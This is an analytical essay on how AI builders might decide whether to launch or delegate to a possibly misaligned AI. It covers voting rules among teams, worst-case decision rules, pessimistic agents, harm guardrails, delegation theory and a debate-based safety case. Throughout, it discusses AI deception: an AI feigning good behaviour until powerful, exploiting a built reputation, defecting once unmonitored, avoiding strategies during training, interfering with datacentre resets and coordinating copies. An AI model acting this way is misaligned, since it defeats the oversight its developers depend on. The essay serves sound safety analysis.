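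| Approvals needed | Friendly AIs blocked | Unfriendly AIs launched | Loss if failure is 0 | Loss if failure is −900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | almost none | 41% | 18 | 203 |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Four | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Five | 23% | 0.001% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Requiring approval from four of the five teams is best in both cases. Giving every team a veto is worse than a simple majority if failure means extinction, but better if failure could be far worse than extinction. These rules are much less effective when the teams make the same mistakes. If a shared flaw leads all five teams to judge 5% of unfriendly AIs to be friendly, they will launch at least that 5% even if every team has a veto.

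### Dissidents who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds examples like Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone. If so, a general rule of deference would block even more good actions.

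But the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. As one commenter replied, that wasn't true of Ellsberg and the officials who kept the papers secret. Cases like these are weak evidence about AI teams that all want a good outcome. A dissident's mistakes are also easier to accept when others can correct them, and correcting them may be impossible after an AI launch.

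Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes the more limited objection that society often manages the curse without anyone having to defer. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

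The critics of conformity are right that teams under pressure to agree may stop looking for their own evidence, which would make their votes less independent. Another commenter's advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" would keep the teams' judgements separate until the vote.

### Leaving the decision to someone worse

A cautious team may also fear that if it defers, a less careful rival will launch instead. Tan calls this extra reason to go first a *saviour premium*, and calculates it by multiplying the harm a catastrophe would do by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If the harm is 100 and a team gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, the premium is 20. The premium grows with the harm, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race.

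The rival may believe that it has the advantage instead, and at most one of them can be right. Teams also make errors in estimating their advantage, and the team that most overestimates its advantage will be the most eager to launch. The curse therefore affects the decision to launch to save the world from a rival as much as any other decision to launch.

Sometimes the rival really is worse and won't stop. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to obey a vote, while the fifth wants to vote too but will go ahead whatever the result. If the four hold back, the fifth decides for everyone. In such cases, Legg's argument for going first with the safer AI applies.

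Payments between rivals solve only part of this problem. In Tan's model, if the second team received half of the winner's gains, neither would have a financial reason to go first, but the saviour premium would remain. A rule that binds everyone would remove both motives, because a team that held back would no longer be leaving the decision to a rival. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't slow down safely on their own, and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

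## Rules that plan for the worst plausible case

The voting rules and the corrections for several teams all assume that somebody can state a probability and multiply it by the stakes. People dispute this method when there is a tiny chance of an enormous harm, because the product may be a poor guide to what to do, and when nobody can narrow the probability down to a single number.

### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

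Suppose releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, multiplies the two numbers and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Kent did the same multiplication for particle colliders.

But Häggström won't forbid the release because of that product alone. He gives it serious weight, but notes that decision theorists have never settled whether a very small probability multiplied by a very large consequence should determine what we do. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

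We might hesitate to use such a rule because its answer depends on how large a harm somebody can imagine. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Counting them, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to ten billion expected deaths. Some of his larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even when the risk is one in 10³⁰. Häggström thinks that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Nobody could live by a rule that counted trillions of expected deaths each time they crossed a street.

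We also have no evidence for probabilities this small. We couldn't use any record of past events to distinguish a risk of one in 10²⁰ from a risk of one in 10³⁰, yet the expected harm differs by a factor of ten billion.

The same arithmetic can also justify recklessness. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a future worth 10¹⁵ points and otherwise kills everyone. Its expected value is 1,000, which beats a safe baseline of 90. Anyone who refuses that gamble needs a reason to trust the estimate of 8,000 expected deaths more. A fairly good reason is that the eight billion people already exist, and engineers sometimes have to estimate one-in-a-million risks.

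Any limit below which developers ignore or accept a risk has to cover all releases together, because small risks add up. If every developer ignored risks under one in a million, a thousand releases could together carry a risk of nearly one in a thousand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI their *Faust parameter*, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns that if companies allowed themselves 2% for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

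This first dispute may not matter much for AI. Häggström thinks the current risk is well above 10%, and even at 10% the ordinary calculation doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But other informed people think the risk is a hundred times smaller.

### When nobody can give a single number

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group at 25%. Lohn thinks a single probability is the wrong tool because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness.

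Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides have a star. Someone who guesses the chance of rolling a star from the visible sides will say one in three, which hides how little they know.

An expert's 25% can hide the same thing. One expert may have evidence that points 25% towards catastrophe and 75% away from it. Another may have evidence worth 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against, with no idea about the remaining 99.6%. Both would answer "25%". But the first expert's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 75%, while the second's could be anything from 0.3% to 99.9%. (Lohn warns that these figures stop being simple limits on a probability when analysts combine conflicting evidence.)

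If we assign equal probabilities because we don't know the real ones, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: AI progress stalls, people ban the research, the AI is aligned, or people can oversee it. Someone with no idea how likely each safeguard is to work might give each a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, which makes the chance of doom 6.25%.

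But if people would need an aligned AI to oversee other AIs, oversight is less likely to work after alignment has failed. Grossi's even split then gives 9.4%. One further safeguard that nobody has thought of would lower the original figure to 3.1%, and four would lower it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give even a range.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, similarly argue that the main obstacle is listing the possible catastrophes. They propose writing detailed scenarios and then assessing them as an insurance underwriter would. This could add catastrophes to the list, but it can't show when the list is complete.

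### Choosing by the worst case

Grossi traces the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't, to Frank Knight in 1921 and John Maynard Keynes in 1937. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which the distinction matters. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because the second urn can't have both fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

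In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that does explain it. The chooser starts with a set C of probability distributions instead of one. For each option f, the chooser calculates the expected utility under every distribution in C, keeps the lowest result, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest:

**choose f to maximise min E_P[u(f)] over all P in C.**

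A bet that pays 100 scores 0 on the unknown urn, because that urn might contain no balls of the chosen colour. The same bet on the known urn scores 50. If C contains only one distribution, the rule gives the ordinary expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they followed this worst-case rule. The most distinctive condition is *uncertainty aversion*, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since mixing is a way to hedge. The theorem gives no guidance on which distributions to include in C, and choosing them is the hard part of applying the rule.

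The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less extreme rule, which gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 1/2 gives the midpoint of the range.

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is between 30% and 95% if the builders run their AI, and between 50% and 60% if they wait. The last column uses a much wider range for waiting.

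| Rule | Run (30–95%) | Wait (50–60%) | Wait (10–100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Hurwicz, 80% weight on the worst case | 43 | 52 | 28 |
| Midpoint | 62.5 | 55 | 55 |
| Best case | 95 | 60 | 100 |

With the narrow range, the midpoints favour running the AI and the worst-case rule favours waiting. Hurwicz's rule favours waiting if the worst case gets more than about 64% of the weight. With the wide range, the worst-case rule favours running the AI, although the AI is no safer and the midpoint for waiting is still 55%. Hurwicz's rule also favours running it if the worst case gets more than 20% of the weight, so a more pessimistic team is more willing to launch.

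Under the worst-case rule, caution therefore applies to whichever option has the lower bottom end, which may be waiting rather than running the AI. The result depends partly on which dangers people have thought about. A safety researcher who has spent years imagining how an AI could fail, and little time imagining wars or plagues, will have a wide range for running the AI and a narrow one for waiting. A general who worries mainly about a rival may have the opposite ranges.

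Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares options by how much better the rejected one might have been. With the narrow range, running could be 30 points worse than waiting (60 − 30), while waiting could be 45 points worse than running (95 − 50), so the rule favours running. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with the worst-case rule, though the two agree only in special cases. With two options whose ranges are independent, minimax regret always picks the one with the higher midpoint.

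Other rules can leave more than one option open. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules, including one that permits any option that is best under at least one plausible probability distribution. Here it would permit both running the AI and waiting, so it wouldn't help a team decide between them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, hold that once we have discarded options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, there is no single best way to choose among the rest.

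The rules agree in some important cases. If an unfriendly AI would cause mass suffering, valued at −900, running the AI is worth between −600 and 50. Waiting is still worth 50 to 60 if its failures lead only to extinction, so no rule in the table ranks running above waiting.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an AI agent that learns from rewards and follows the worst-case rule. The rule is meant to stop the agent from causing disasters that its designers can't list in advance. The agent is a mathematical ideal, and running it in a complicated world would take far too much computation.

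The agent starts with a long list of world models, each of which assigns probabilities to the observations and reward that could follow each possible action. The agent updates the models' probabilities with Bayes' rule as it gains experience. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the plan for which this is highest.

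For example, suppose there are four models, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A familiar plan earns 0.6 in all of them. An untried plan earns 0.9 in the first two, 0.1 in the third and nothing in the fourth. The untried plan has the higher average, about 0.82. If β is 95%, the agent considers the first three models and keeps to the familiar plan. If β is 85%, it considers only the first two and chooses the untried plan.

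The agent does not consider the fourth model in either case. A worst-case rule over *plausible* models can therefore be less cautious than an expected-value rule, which would count a 2% chance of catastrophe and might base the decision on it if the stakes were high enough.

A very pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

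Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event such as human extinction, a gloomy model could match the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, the gloomy model and the true one predict the same observations, so no experience can favour one over the other. As long as the gloomy model remains in the plausible set, every plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or hands over to its mentor.

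The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

**(1 − β) / w,**

where w is the probability that the agent gave the gloomy model at the start. With thousands or millions of models to consider, w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, β must be 99.999999% to keep the risk down to 1%. At a β of 95% the formula gives a number far above one, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model and its gloomy twin both gain probability before the agent takes over.

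The proof also assumes that the real world is among the agent's models, that the real mentor is among its models of the mentor, and that the models are rich enough to represent the event. Preventing a catastrophe altogether also requires a mentor who won't cause it. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no date by which the agent will have caught up.

### What carries over to a launch decision

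The gloomy twin is the most useful idea for deciding whether to run an AI. The gloomy twin of "this AI is friendly" is "this AI behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending". Both hypotheses predict good behaviour in every test the AI takes without that power, so passing more of those tests can't make the first more likely relative to the second. Builders need evidence that distinguishes the two, perhaps from examining the AI's internals, before they can drop the second from the set of plausible hypotheses.

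The rest of the scheme fits a launch less well. The theorem covers unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing human extinction may also avoid curing ageing. People build a powerful AI because they want it to do things that have never been done. A team that copied the agent would leave the launch to a mentor, but nobody has the experience a mentor would need, because nobody has safely launched a superintelligence.

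The agent also relies on its mentor's routine remaining safe, which it may not in an emergency. If an asteroid is coming and the AI might be unfriendly, there could be a plausible model in which everyone dies if the AI is run, and another in which everyone dies if it isn't. The agent would ask its mentor what to do, but a team with nobody to ask would be left with two options that the rule ranks equally.

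### Blocking actions one at a time

Pessimism may work better as a check on an AI that is already running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, though only one theory is right. If the members vote, the majority may outvote the one who is right. If we act on the most alarmed member's estimate, we can't underestimate the danger. Real theories aren't equally plausible, though, so one version considers a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

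Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 10%. Three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and under these theories the chance of harm from an action is 1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The probability-weighted average is 4.2%. With α at 4%, the guardrail includes the third theory and uses its 60% estimate, so it blocks the action. With α at 10%, it excludes the third theory, so the estimate falls to 2% and it allows the action.

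Bengio and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is high enough at every step if α is less than 5% of the true theory's initial probability. If that probability was 1%, α must be below 0.05%, which includes very many alarming theories.

They tested the guardrail in 10,000 simulated games. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten actions, and too large a reward set off an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high α, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the ordinary average, and sometimes allowed more deaths for less reward.

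This simulation isn't quite a fair test of pessimism, because it drew the truth from exactly the distribution that the agent assumed at the start. The average therefore used the right probabilities. The case for a worst-case rule is that we usually don't know the right probabilities, so a test in which the agent began with badly wrong ones would be more informative.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems. Another is that the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail misjudges.

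### Does the worst-case rule waste information?

Bayesians, who think a rational person should assign a single probability to each event, object that the worst-case rule can make people avoid learning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that most economists would call this behaviour absurd.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White that shows how this can happen. Suppose you can choose between a certain 40 points and a bet that gives you 100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet is worth 50 on average, so you take it. Now somebody picks a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of the coin and its denial on the other. They put whichever is true on the heads side and paint over the coin's markings, so you can't tell which side is heads.

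If you see the claim land face up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 100%. The bet's worst case drops to 0, so you take the 40. You would do the same if you saw the denial. Under this rule, you would therefore give up as many as 10 points to avoid looking.

One reply is that looking is relevant, because anyone who thought the claim more likely true than false, or the reverse, would learn something about the coin. A more practical reply is to score whole plans before looking. The plan "take the bet whatever lands face up" has a worst case of 50. A team that uses the worst-case rule should similarly decide, before it tests its AI, what it will do after each possible result. It must then be willing to stick to that plan even when applying the rule again after the test would mean stopping.

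Scoring whole plans also deals with a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet on a coin of unknown bias loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet does the opposite. Each has a worst case of −10, so someone who judges them separately by their worst cases refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that people need precise probabilities. Chandler and others replied that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this.

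The dependence on what counts as plausible is harder to fix. Suppose we know that waiting is worth 50, and an AI passes a test that 95% of friendly AIs and 10% of unfriendly ones would pass.

| Plausible chance of friendliness before the test | After the test | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–90% | 51–99% | Run |
| 1–99% | 9–99.9% | Wait |
| 0–100% | 0–100% | Wait |

The team in the last row can never learn anything, however many tests the AI passes, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Defenders of imprecise probabilities generally reply that complete ignorance is a useless or unreasonable starting point. Some would also discard any starting probability that made the evidence very unlikely. But nobody has a good argument for starting at 10% instead of 1%, and in the table, whether the AI runs depends on that choice.

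A Bayesian would take a weighted average of the starting probabilities. This gives a single number again and uses whatever the team knows about which estimates are more believable. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing the weights. They call firm conclusions that rest on such assumptions *incredible certitude*. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) themselves concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods don't establish what makes a belief reasonable.

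Averaging still seems the better choice when a team has some evidence about the weights, such as a record of how often similar estimates were right. Without such evidence, the team can at least work out which estimates would change its decision. In the first example, running has a worst case of 30 and waiting has a worst case of 50. The two rules would lead to the same choice if new evidence ruled out every chance below 50% for running, or brought the midpoint of the range for running below 55%. A team that is able to wait should look for that evidence before it argues about which rule to follow.

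## Trusting an imperfect AI with some decisions but not all

The decision to run an AI is usually all or nothing, but people rarely trust anyone that way. Someone may let an accountant prepare their taxes without letting the accountant choose their doctor, and a company may let an AI fix its software without giving it access to the company's bank account.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when this kind of limited trust is rational. In its model, a *principal* (the person in charge) decides whether to hand a choice to an *agent*, such as an AI, while uncertain what the agent believes or wants. The right decision depends on the agent's *accuracy* (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its *alignment* (how well its values match the principal's) and its *reach* (which problems and options are open to it).

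For a single decision, the principal should delegate if

**E[u(agent's choice)] ≥ E[u(principal's own choice)].**

Here u is the principal's utility, and E is an average over everything the principal is unsure of, including the agent's beliefs and aims. Suppose the principal must bet one point on a question with two answers that seem equally likely, and the agent will be at least 80% confident of the right answer, whichever it is. Guessing gains the principal nothing on average, while delegating the bet wins the point every time.

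### Why delegating everything demands so much

A principal who delegates *every* possible decision needs far more than this. Even if the agent shares the principal's values and faces the same problems, the principal must *totally trust* its beliefs. For any quantity X and any number t,

**E[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.**

A principal totally trusts an agent if, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal expects it to be at least t too. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deference Done Better* that total trust is necessary and sufficient for delegating every decision to the agent.

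To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that when the agent values a company at 100 or more, the principal would expect it to be worth only 90. If the agent can choose between the company and a payment of just under 100, it will take the company whenever it values the company at 100 or more, and in exactly those cases the principal would rather have the cash.

Herrmann and colleagues then allow the agent's values to differ as well. They prove that delegating everything is rational only if the agent prefers option *a* to option *b* whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants.

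The proof turns a single disagreement into a decision that the principal should keep. Suppose one kind of AI prefers *b*, while a principal who knew that this was the kind they had would prefer *a*. Construct two new options. One gives *a* if the AI is of this kind, the other gives *b* if it is, and both give the same fixed result if it isn't. The AI knows its own mind, so an AI of this kind picks the option containing *b*. The new options differ only when the AI is of this kind, and then the principal prefers the one containing *a*. The principal therefore expects to do better by choosing it directly. (The proof assumes that such made-to-order options are always available, and that an agent with no preference might pick either.)

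This severe standard doesn't imply that builders need near-perfect alignment before they run an AI. The theorem shows that the principal would lose on some decision, but the loss could be small and the decision might never come up. An AI that ran the world just as we would like, except that it made the parks slightly too big, would fail the test. The required probability, p\*, depends only on whether running the AI is better overall.

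The theorem is more worrying for a powerful AI, because such an AI could bring about the very decisions on which it disagrees with us.

### When a biased agent is still worth using

The standard is much easier to meet when it covers only one kind of decision. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and a forecaster will say either 60% or 40%. The principal knows that the forecaster is far too timid, since it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. If a ticket costs 50 and pays 100 if it rains, the principal gains nothing on average by deciding alone whether to buy it, but gains 25 on average by letting the forecaster decide. At any other price, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone.

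The two would still disagree if the ticket cost 90. The forecaster would refuse it even at a forecast of 60%, but a principal who heard that forecast would know the ticket was a sure win. The principal would therefore do better still to hear the forecast and then decide. *Local trust*, an essay on limited deference, recommends combining an expert's judgement with your own where you can. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) advises treating an AI's opinion as one part of the evidence, partly because people who always defer lose their own skills. People have no time for this when an AI makes thousands of decisions an hour, so they often have to choose between delegating the decisions and doing without the AI.

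Better information can also outweigh a difference in values. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points for her, with equal odds. She always opens it, because she gains 2 points on average. Bob knows more, because he sees one of the two values that the box *doesn't* contain, but he may also gain or lose something himself by opening it.

An unbiased Bob would leave the box shut after ruling out the 8, since −5 and 3 average −1. That would raise Alice's average to 2.33. The table shows the same example with other biases.

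| Bob's private gain from opening | What Bob does | Alice's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 | Always opens | 2.00 |
| Between −1.5 and 1 | Leaves it shut only if he has ruled out the 8 | 2.33 |
| Between −5.5 and −1.5 | Opens only if he has ruled out the −5 | 1.83 |
| Less than −5.5 | Never opens | 0 |

Bob's bias harms Alice only if it changes what he does. If he loses 1 point by opening the box, he makes the same choices as an unbiased Bob, and she should delegate. In the original example, his private gain from opening it is equally likely to be 4 or −3. Delegating then gives her an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

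If she thinks Bob either has a small bias or loses 3 by opening, she should delegate when the probability of a small bias is at least one in three. This threshold is p\* again, with values of 2.33 for a good agent, 1.83 for a bad one and 2.00 for the baseline.

Reach can matter even when two people have the same beliefs and values. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and earns an average of 0.67 points per box if she opens only those worth opening. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, and would earn her an average of 1.90. She could give him up to 1.23 points per box and still come out ahead. But if Bob could also open a sixth box that gained him points and lost her 10, her average would fall to slightly below zero. Greater reach therefore increases both the benefit of a well-aligned agent and the danger of a badly aligned one.

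### Scoring an agent before hiring it

A principal usually has to delegate before knowing which decisions will come up. For offers that can be accepted or rejected, Herrmann and colleagues propose scoring whoever decides by their *loss*, L, which is the average value lost through mistakes, counting both bad offers accepted and good offers missed. If the principal and the agent would face the same offers, the principal should delegate when the agent's loss is lower than the principal's.

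If the agent's reach would change which offers come in, they compare L − G instead, where G is the average gain from accepting good offers, and still prefer the lower value.

This second score can lead to bad decisions, because it equals the value of missed opportunities minus the actual payoff. Someone who wants the highest expected payoff should not count missed opportunities separately.

One of the paper's examples shows that the formula can favour hiring someone who loses the principal money. A box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, with equal odds, and Alice leaves it shut because opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob, who weighs gains and losses by their square roots, sees one of the values the box doesn't contain. His choices would earn her about $23 on average, but he charges $50. Under the formula, hiring him improves her score from 87.5 to about 33. But she ends up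 about $27 behind on average if she always pays him, and about $2 behind if she pays only when he opens the box. (The scores in the paper are different because it also counts avoided losses as gains, but they favour hiring him too.) The principal should compare expected payoffs instead.

Deciding whether to trust a real AI with a decision requires several estimates. Suppose a company must approve or reject changes to its software. Nine in ten changes are good. Approving a good change earns 10 points, and approving a bad one loses 40. Human reviewers approve 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, for an average of 7.3 points per change. An AI gives speed more weight than the company does, and approves 98% of the good changes and 25% of the bad ones. It averages 7.8 points, so the company should use it.

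If a bad change costs C instead of 40, the AI's advantage is 0.72 − 0.005C. The company should therefore keep human reviewers for any class of changes where a bad one costs more than 144.

The company could measure error rates on past changes whose results it knows. It also has to estimate how often each kind of change will arise and how much damage a mistake would do. The hardest part is estimating which new decisions would arise because the AI was in charge, since there is no record of those.

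### Hidden aims and good records

An AI with hidden aims could have a good average error rate and still fail on the most important decisions. Suppose one change in 10,000 would let the AI take over the company's servers, losing the company 100,000 points. An AI that approved every such change would lose an average of 10 points per change across all changes, more than the 7.8 it gains. A test on 1,000 changes would have a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones.

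Asking an agent how confident it is helps only if enough agents answer honestly. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a fee when a user delegates to it, and so may exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the user, she would pay 30 to avoid doing it herself, and the agent charges 10. She should delegate to an agent that reports high confidence only if such agents are right at least 80% of the time. If honest agents are right 95% of the time when they report high confidence, and dishonest ones 50%, at least two-thirds of those reports must come from honest agents.

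The principal could also learn by trial, sometimes delegating and sometimes not, and comparing the results. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, this approach usually led to the right policy, but they warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

People give an AI more freedom as they get used to it. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This makes sense if the later tasks resemble the earlier ones, but experience with those tasks is a poor reason to trust the agent with something much more important.

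*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how someone with uncertain motives can build a reputation through reliable service, and when they would gain by exploiting it. If an AI could gain 10 points by betraying its users today or 1,000 by doing so later, it should wait, keeping a perfect record, as long as it sees more than a 1% chance of getting the larger opportunity.

It may make sense to trust an AI with low-stakes decisions first and raise the stakes gradually. Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studies partners who don't know each other's intentions and finds that they generally do best by starting small. Partners soon reveal whether they are good or bad, and good ones can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. But this depends on bad partners having a reason to betray early, and a patient AI that expects to gain more power may have none.

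*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) includes a player that cooperates until its partner stops monitoring it and then defects. A strategy of monitoring trusted partners less still did well against it. That is encouraging for everyday work, where people can respond to a betrayal in the next round, but they would have no such chance after an irreversible launch.

### Side effects and small delegations that add up

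Dorst and colleagues define trust on a single topic, such as tomorrow's weather, as a willingness to delegate any decision whose result depends only on that topic. Whether to carry an umbrella depends almost entirely on the weather. Few tasks for an AI depend on only one topic, since a change that speeds up a program may also weaken its security or make it harder for people to understand. In the software example, the AI's advantage is only about half a point per change, so side effects that lose more than that would reverse the decision.

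Delegation itself can have side effects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through many small changes in the economy, culture and government, without any dramatic takeover. As AI replaces people in more roles, institutions depend on people less and have less reason to serve them.

Each decision to delegate to an AI could look sensible to whoever makes it, even if together these decisions leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 1 point by delegating a task, but every delegation makes AI slightly harder to correct, so each of the 100 firms loses 0.03 points. A firm that considers only itself sees a net gain of 0.97 from delegating, whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, each gains 1 point and loses 3, for a net loss of 2.

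Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and change course, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but a firm in the example gains nothing by resisting alone. Resistance would have to lead to a limit that binds all the firms.

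### A safety argument that works only at low stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines precisely when people can tolerate an AI's mistakes. In it, ρ is the most damage any single decision can do, and k is how long it takes to retrain the AI on its latest decisions. A situation is *low-stakes* if ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If retraining works well, the total loss over T decisions should grow roughly in proportion to ρk√T, so four times as many decisions would only about double the loss. Christiano concedes that things could still go very wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

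*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The one it sketches is for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

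They would train the AI through debates, in which one AI argues for an answer and another challenges it. The training rewards whichever does better in the eyes of a simulated human judge. The safety case makes four claims:

1. The AI has learned to debate well.
2. An AI that debates well gives correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
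4. At that error rate, the AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

They don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. One major gap is that an AI might avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

Suppose, though, that the first three claims are true, and that the AI takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. It will make about ten errors per run. If sabotaging the research takes 30 bad actions and errors occur at random, the chance of sabotage is about one in five million. If a single bad action is enough, sabotage is almost certain, and reducing the chance of it to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

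Even at low stakes, the one-in-five-million figure is too optimistic for an AI that chooses when to err. A 1% average over 100 runs allows 1,000 errors, and the AI could make 30 of them in a single run. It might also spread the sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre to prevent this, but they acknowledge that an AI might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating. They also worry about true but subtly misleading statements, which may look harmless one at a time.

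At high stakes, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough for disaster. The third fails too, because a mistake could leave developers unable to correct the AI. They would need to know in advance that the AI wasn't just behaving well until it had the power to do otherwise. The debates were supposed to remove that need by catching bad behaviour as it occurred.

Buhl and colleagues suggest checking an AI's proposed actions before it carries them out, and using the methods that detect strategic behaviour in training to look for it elsewhere. They are far from confident that either would be enough. More immediately, they hope that a carefully confined AI could do the safety research needed for more dangerous ones.

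How much harm an error in that research could do depends on how people use it. A false paper about how to store data might waste a month, but one that leads builders to launch a superintelligence could do as much damage as the launch itself. Under the sketch, a paper must pass several debates before it is accepted, but all of them may miss the same flaw. Before relying on a paper to justify a launch, builders would need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI that wrote the paper or the debates that approved it.

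## Release decisions for commercial AI models

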